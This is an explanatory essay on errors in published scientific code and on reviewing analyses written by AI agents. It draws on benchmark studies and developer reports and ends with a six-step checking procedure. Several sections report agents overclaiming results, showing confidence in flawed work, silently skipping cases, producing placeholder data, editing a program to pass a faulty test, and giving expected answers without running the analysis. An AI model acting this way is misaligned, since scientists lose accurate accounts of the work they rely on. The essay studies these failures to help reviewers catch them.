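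Both views are reasonable. Two dozen damaged names in a list of thousands will rarely invalidate a paper's conclusions. But Ziemann and colleagues also searched a public repository where scientists share data, and found converted names in 228 of 574 Excel files with gene lists. Someone studying the septin genes could download one of those files and miss the genes they need.

Errors can even help by accident. The faulty version of the BLOSUM matrices was better at finding related proteins than the corrected one. The size of a coding mistake is also a poor guide to its effect. A single reversed sign led to Chang's retractions, while the AFNI bug lasted 15 years and probably changed far fewer conclusions than the statistical assumption used in the same analyses.

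### Why the known cases give no error rate

A collection of famous cases can't be used to estimate what share of published analyses contain a serious coding error. Nobody knows how many other analyses were checked as carefully and found to be sound, and the collection leaves out all errors that remain undiscovered.

Coding errors are more likely to be found when they produce strange results, so the known errors aren't typical. Suppose 1,000 published analyses contain a serious error. In 100 of them the result is strange, such as a shrimp virus in a human tumor, and someone eventually investigates half of these and finds the error. The other 900 give unsurprising results, and only nine of their errors are found. A reader who generalized from the 59 known cases would conclude that about 85% of serious errors produce strange results, when the true share is 10%.

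Fame and openness also affect which errors are found. Critics are more likely to recheck a study that promises a blood test for cancer than one that few people read, and they can recheck a study only if its data are available. The source code of Chang's conversion program wasn't available, and the error emerged only after other laboratories had done their own experiments. Retractions are an even poorer measure of how common coding errors are, because they mix honest mistakes with misconduct, and the Duke case seems to have involved both.

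The gene-name searches come closest to a real error rate because they covered every paper of a defined kind. But they looked for only one mistake, which a program can find by searching thousands of files for text such as "2-Sep". No similar search can find swapped sample labels or a reversed comparison. The 30.9% figure includes every paper with at least one damaged name, however little the damage mattered.

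#### What this means for AI-written code

None of these cases measures how often AI-written analysis code is wrong. Agents may avoid some of these mistakes, for example by using scripts instead of spreadsheets, but make others more often.

Corrections to recent papers will be slow to fill this gap. The errors in the MsbA structures and the NMR scripts each went unnoticed for about five years, and those in the cancer microbiome study for three. At that pace, many of the errors in analyses that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026 won't be noticed until around 2030. But scientists now also use AI to check published work, which could shorten the delay.

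A correction that reports only an error in the code also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. The chemists who used the NMR scripts had no reason to record their operating system, so nobody could later separate the sound results from the doubtful ones. Authors who don't record which code a model wrote, and which model wrote it, will create the same problem. A small number of corrections attributed to AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI-written code is reliable.

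## Checking AI-written analyses before their results are used

Mistakes in AI-written analyses may take years to be corrected, so scientists who want to use a result before then have to look for mistakes themselves. Recent tests suggest checking the input files, the settings and the interpretation of the output, because agents often get these wrong even though they usually pick suitable programs and get them to run.

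### Pipelines that finish with the wrong contents

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten complete analyses, such as comparing gene activity between groups or finding the genetic variant behind cystic fibrosis. Each analysis had to run in under four hours with 48 gigabytes of memory, which favored analyses of small organisms. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every required step, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90% of them. GLM-4.7, the best of the models that anyone can download, completed 82.5%.

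These figures measure how many steps an LLM judge counted as completed, not whether the results were accurate. The judge was instructed to prioritize evidence of completion over correct numbers, so an agent could score 100% with wrong results.

Fa and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 run nine of the tasks four times each, and measured how far the results overlapped (the number of items that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either). The overlap was 0.98 for the RNA sequencing task, which used DESeq2, but 0.11 for a single-cell task and zero for one on evolving bacteria. The average for the nine tasks was 0.48. (The paper gives 0.43, apparently because it counts the tenth task, which ran only once, as a zero.) Some of these differences may come from defensible choices, but a scientist who runs the agent only once has no sign that another run could give a different answer.

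The researchers then interfered with each task in three ways.

The first test used corrupted input files, and the agent noticed the corruption in seven of the ten tasks. In three of those seven it carried on anyway, for example by downloading other reference data, and in another it continued until a program failed. Li and Ho saw a similar gap in GeneBench-Pro between noticing a problem and acting on it. In the cystic fibrosis task, the agent overlooked scrambled sample information and reported a wrong answer. Corruption of this kind is especially dangerous because the file still opens normally, whereas an unreadable file will usually stop the pipeline whatever the agent does.

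Decoy files misled the agent in two tasks. In one, its code loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, including the genome of an organism that didn't belong in the analysis. In the other, it searched a virus database when the task required a bacterial one.

Padding the prompt with related but unnecessary text lowered completion by 28 percentage points on average. Completion fell by 100 points on three tasks but rose by 75 on one. The extra text probably didn't help that much, so single runs evidently vary a lot, and the average is only a rough guide. Newer models may also cope better with all three kinds of interference.

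### Suitable tools and unsuitable settings

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 tasks from disease surveillance, in which laboratories sequence samples from patients, farms or wastewater to find and track pathogens. The agent gets the data and the context but no method, and a program grades its final answer.

Sixteen combinations of a model and the software that runs it made 3,962 gradable attempts. Two tied for first at 50.2%, one using Claude Opus 4.8 and the other GPT-5.5. These rates leave out refusals, and the rate for Claude covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. Counting the other 17 as failures would lower it to about 42%, which is closer to what a laboratory would experience.

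Bhasin and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that agents almost always used established programs. The mistakes were in the choice of references, thresholds, filters and normalization (the adjustment that makes samples comparable).

For example, suppose a wastewater sample gives 2 million reads, 40 of them from a dangerous virus. If the agent filters out every organism with less than 0.01% of the reads, it will leave out the virus, because the cutoff is 200 reads. If a later sample has 40 reads from the virus out of 20 million, comparing the raw counts would suggest that nothing has changed, although the virus's share of the reads has fallen tenfold.

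Agents also drew wrong conclusions from the right analysis. They did worst at spotting unexpected organisms or signals, with an average pass rate of 20%. They often failed because they dismissed a rare but dangerous organism as background.

Bhasin and colleagues don't count how often each kind of choice was to blame. The grader may also have rejected some defensible choices, because the reference answers come from standard workflows and the literature, and only the team's own experts reviewed the tasks. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it also appears in Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026), which describes a test where agents had to match gene names between two versions of an annotation. The obvious guess, dropping a zero, turns B9J08_001458 into B9J08_01458, which is a different gene. Comparing the protein sequences gives the right match, B9J08_03708. Two models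 at first dropped the zero and reported that the activity of SCF1, the gene of interest, hadn't changed, but they later corrected themselves.

### Evidence from real use

Scientists often send agents vaguer requests than benchmark builders do. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the opening messages, with any attached files, from 178 real sessions on the platform of their company, K-Dense. There were no reference answers. Three LLM judges examined each of the 1,602 runs, including its output files, and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 8 meant a scientist would accept the work with minor edits.

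Scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33, and all nine models scored higher on communication, so clear writing is a poor sign that an analysis is right. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges marked in 31.4% of their assessments. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A long record of checks doesn't guarantee that the summary matches the results. Claude Opus 5 checked its own work about 24 times per run, yet the judges marked overclaiming in a third of their assessments of it.

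Almost half of the runs (47.9%) left no output file. Some requests need only a written answer, and the judges complained of missing files in just 22.6% of assessments. But a scientist who asked for a data analysis and received only text would have very little to check.

LLMs gave all of these scores, and no human scored any of the runs. One judge rated 22% of the runs fully successful, and another rated 49% fully successful. At least one of the three judges flagged overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three flagged it in only 12.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own runs as well as those of other models, and it favored its own by about 0.8 points after Brueckner and colleagues adjusted for its general strictness. The ranking of the top models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between accuracy and communication is better supported because it appears for every model.

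#### Reports from software developers

In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report OpenAI published in July 2026, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected eight accounts of agents repairing, speeding up or rewriting scientific software. One team replaced 15 quality-control tools for RNA data with a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from 15 hours 34 minutes to about 15 minutes.

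The teams measured these gains themselves, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat every measurement. They also collected the accounts after the work was done, without a common protocol, so readers can't tell from the report how often such projects fail.

The teams' descriptions of errors are probably more reliable, since they had little reason to invent faults in their own projects. Agents changed default settings and silently skipped cases, and the output still looked plausible. OpenAI's shorter summary, also titled *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), adds that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. In seven of the eight projects, people decided when the program was good enough.

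One of those projects was a new version of STAR, a popular aligner. On 10,000 yeast reads, the new program agreed with the old one on 99.8% of single reads. To get agreement above 90%, the developers had to follow individual reads through both programs. The programs still disagreed on about 18 reads, and at the same rate they would disagree on about 37,000 in a sample of 20 million. These would hardly matter if they were spread over all the genes, but if most came from a few similar genes, they could change the results for those genes, so it's worth checking which genes the disagreements come from.

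The checks can be wrong too. In another project, a faulty test reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the program to fix it.

#### How much do scientists check?

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in research is moving to experiments and validation.

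These are the scientists' own estimates. Much of the backlog may be waiting for laboratory work, so it doesn't measure how much AI-written code goes unchecked.

Records of what people did are better evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. The true rate of checking for analysis code could be much higher or lower, because reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists may have checked other answers outside the chat.

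### Are established tools safer?

If agents often make mistakes in new code, having them run established programs instead might help. Qiu and colleagues tested this in their Galaxy comparison, in which four models made 3,840 runs on 160 tasks, half with Galaxy's analysis tools and half with code the models wrote.

Accuracy was almost the same with and without Galaxy. On BixBench-Verified-50 and CompBioBench, which supplied 150 of the tasks, the difference was at most half a percentage point. The other ten tasks came from Galaxy's own collection of workflows, and agents scored 98.2% on them with Galaxy and 94.6% without it. That gap is about four of 120 attempts, on tasks that suit Galaxy unusually well. The agents also wrote small tools within Galaxy in about 30–40% of tasks, so Qiu and colleagues' comparison wasn't purely between established tools and new code.

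Agents built specially for biology don't seem to be more accurate than general-purpose ones. *BIABench* (2026) ran the same model in six agents, three of them general-purpose, on 16 tasks in biological image analysis. A general-purpose agent came first or tied for first on 14 of the tasks.

The surveillance results suggest that this is because an agent that uses an established aligner avoids the risk of bugs in a new one, but still has to choose the reference genome and interpret the output.

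Established workflows make an analysis easier to inspect because they record every program, version and setting, and keep the intermediate files. In the eight-model test, two runs that used the same unmodified workflows with the same settings produced identical DESeq2 tables. A reviewer can therefore change one setting and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. If the agent instead wrote a long script and edited it along the way, the reviewer may struggle even to tell which version produced the final table.

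Tables from different runs can match and still be wrong. The SCF1 mistake happened in Galaxy too. Galaxy Project also found that the connection between agents and its tools sometimes labeled a failed step "success" and put the error message in the details, where it was easy to miss. Qiu and colleagues say that Galaxy's interface helps scientists validate an agent's work, which is plausible, but they don't report how many more errors scientists catch with it.

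### A review procedure

The six steps below target these failures. They supplement the tests of the program itself, such as hand-worked examples, metamorphic tests and planted signals.

| Step | Failures it targets | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| State the estimand first | Answers to a different question | Judgment |
| Check sample counts at every step | Skipped cases, decoy files | Judgment |
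| Search for placeholder data and swallowed errors | Made-up values, failures labeled "success" | Judgment |
| Vary the main choices | Unsuitable references, thresholds, filters or normalization | Researchers have used it to measure how much choices matter, but it doesn't identify the right choice |
| Rerun from raw data in a clean environment | Missing software, manual edits, results that depend on one computer | Large tests on published code show that it finds code that won't run |
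| Have someone else review the decisions | Misread output, overclaiming | Tests with AI reviewers show some benefit, but they miss errors |

"Judgment" means the failure is well documented, but the evidence here doesn't show how often the step catches it. The procedure as a whole is also untested.

#### Before the agent starts

The scientist should write down the estimand before seeing any results. For the airway cells, it could be the average change in each gene's activity between treated and untreated samples from the same cell line. The scientist should also specify the false discovery rate and the smallest change of interest, because both strongly affect which genes are listed as changed.

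It's better not to tell the agent what result to expect. Bhasin and colleagues found that a revealing file name was often enough for an agent to name the organism and give the expected answer without running the analysis.

#### Following the samples through the pipeline

Suppose a study has 60 patients, and the reviewer counts how many are left after each step.

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Raw data files | 60 |
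| Table of read counts | 60 |
| Read counts joined to patient records | 54 |
| Statistical comparison | 51 |

Six patients disappeared in the third step because their IDs are written like "P-07" in one file and "P7" in the other. Many programs drop unmatched rows without a message when they join two tables. Three more patients were excluded because the statistical model needed their ages, which weren't recorded. If the agent still reports in its summary that the study compared 60 patients, that count is wrong. The result may be wrong as well, for example if most of the nine missing patients came from the same hospital.

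An unexpected increase in a count is just as suspicious as a drop, because the program may have loaded a decoy file or counted a sample twice. Swapped labels don't change the counts, so the reviewer should also compare the sample names at each step and check that a recorded fact, such as each patient's sex, matches the data.

#### Looking for invented values and hidden failures

A swallowed error is one that the code catches and then ignores. For example, a program might read 12 files in a loop and fill in zeros whenever a file fails to open. The final table has all 12 columns, but a gene may appear to be switched off only because a file was damaged.

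The reviewer can search the code for unexplained random numbers, results typed directly into the code, words such as "dummy" and "placeholder", and error handlers that do nothing or supply a default value. Koch and colleagues found placeholder output in some BixBench3 attempts.

A search can miss unusual cases, so it also helps to test the program with a deliberately damaged file. The reviewer copies the data, cuts one of the copied files short and runs the program on the copy. The program should either stop or clearly report which sample is missing. Fa and colleagues also used corrupted files, but this check tests the finished program, which has to work without an agent monitoring it.

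#### Changing one choice at a time

The surveillance benchmark suggests four choices to vary: the reference, the threshold, the filter and the normalization. With two reasonable options for each, there are 16 combinations. Changing one choice at a time takes only five runs, including the original. This can miss cases where two choices affect the result only when both are changed, so the reviewer should then run the analysis with the two choices that had the largest effects both changed.

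If a gene's activity doubles in the original analysis and rises 1.8- to 2.2-fold in the others, the result doesn't depend much on these choices. If one reasonable alternative gives only a 1.1-fold rise, the scientist should report that and try to find out why. Choosing the main analysis in advance prevents anyone from picking the most attractive result afterward.

Agreement between versions is still limited evidence, because they will all be wrong if they use the same mislabeled sample table. The alternatives also have to be defensible, because adding an unsuitable method only makes a sound result look uncertain.

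Running an agent more than once may reveal choices that the reviewer hadn't thought of, and it can be cheap. In the Galaxy Project's test, model fees for runs that reached the same scientific conclusion ranged from $2.82 to $131.83 per run.

#### Starting again on another computer

A clean environment is a new computer, or an isolated container, with only the software listed in the instructions. Many analyses fail when they are run in one. Li and colleagues cite a study that tested more than 9,000 published R scripts this way. On the first attempt 74% crashed, and 56% still didn't work after automated repairs.

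The rerun should start from the raw data, because a processed table may already contain an error, as the cancer microbiome data did when other researchers reused it. Running the analysis on a different operating system could also reveal a problem like the unsorted files in the NMR scripts.

An agent can write the installation instructions, but it shouldn't supervise the rerun, because it might fix problems as they arise. The reviewer would then learn only that the analysis works with the agent's help. The reviewer should compare the new tables with the old ones number by number. A match shows that the record is complete, but not that the analysis is correct, because an error in the code, such as a reversed sign, will recur in the rerun.

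#### Reviewing decisions and claims

The second reviewer needs a short list of the main decisions, the alternatives and the reasons for each choice, because reading thousands of lines of code is a poor use of an expert's time if most mistakes are in the settings. Ideally, the reviewer first sees only the question and a description of the data, and writes down which reference, filters and thresholds would be suitable. Any difference from the agent's choices then needs an explanation.

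Next, the reviewer should take each important claim in the summary and find the number that supports it in an output file. This check targets the overclaiming in K-Bench and also exposes claims that no output file supports.

A model from another company can do some of the checking. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiment, a separate testing model helped but still approved some wrong programs. Human experts are imperfect too, and Gould and colleagues' reviewers barely agreed about the quality of the same analyses. But an expert who knows the organism and the instrument is still the best person to judge whether a threshold makes sense, or whether a surprising result is more likely a discovery or a mistake.

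### Code review at journals

Journals could require some of these checks before publication. Under CODECHECK, a scheme for code review during peer review, someone other than the authors runs a paper's code and certifies which results the code reproduced. The certificate doesn't cover whether the method was suitable.

Even installing the software needed to check an analysis takes time. Li and colleagues cite a test of 98 tools for large biological datasets, in which 57.1% failed when people followed the installation instructions. Each failure took an average of about 70 extra minutes, and 27.6% of the tools still couldn't be installed. If 1,000 submitted papers failed at the same rate, the extra work would take about 670 hours, or 40 minutes per paper. Running a large analysis, comparing its results and writing to the authors would take more time. Agents could probably reduce the installation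 work, as long as they record every change they make.

If a journal had rerun the analyses, it would have repeated the errors in Chang's protein structures and, on the same kind of computer, those in the NMR shifts. A rerun could have helped reveal problems with the Duke predictors, because some of the published gene lists contained genes that the software didn't produce.

A journal with little money for code review should require authors to submit code that runs in a clean environment, so reviewers can spend their time on the decisions made in the analysis and the claims.
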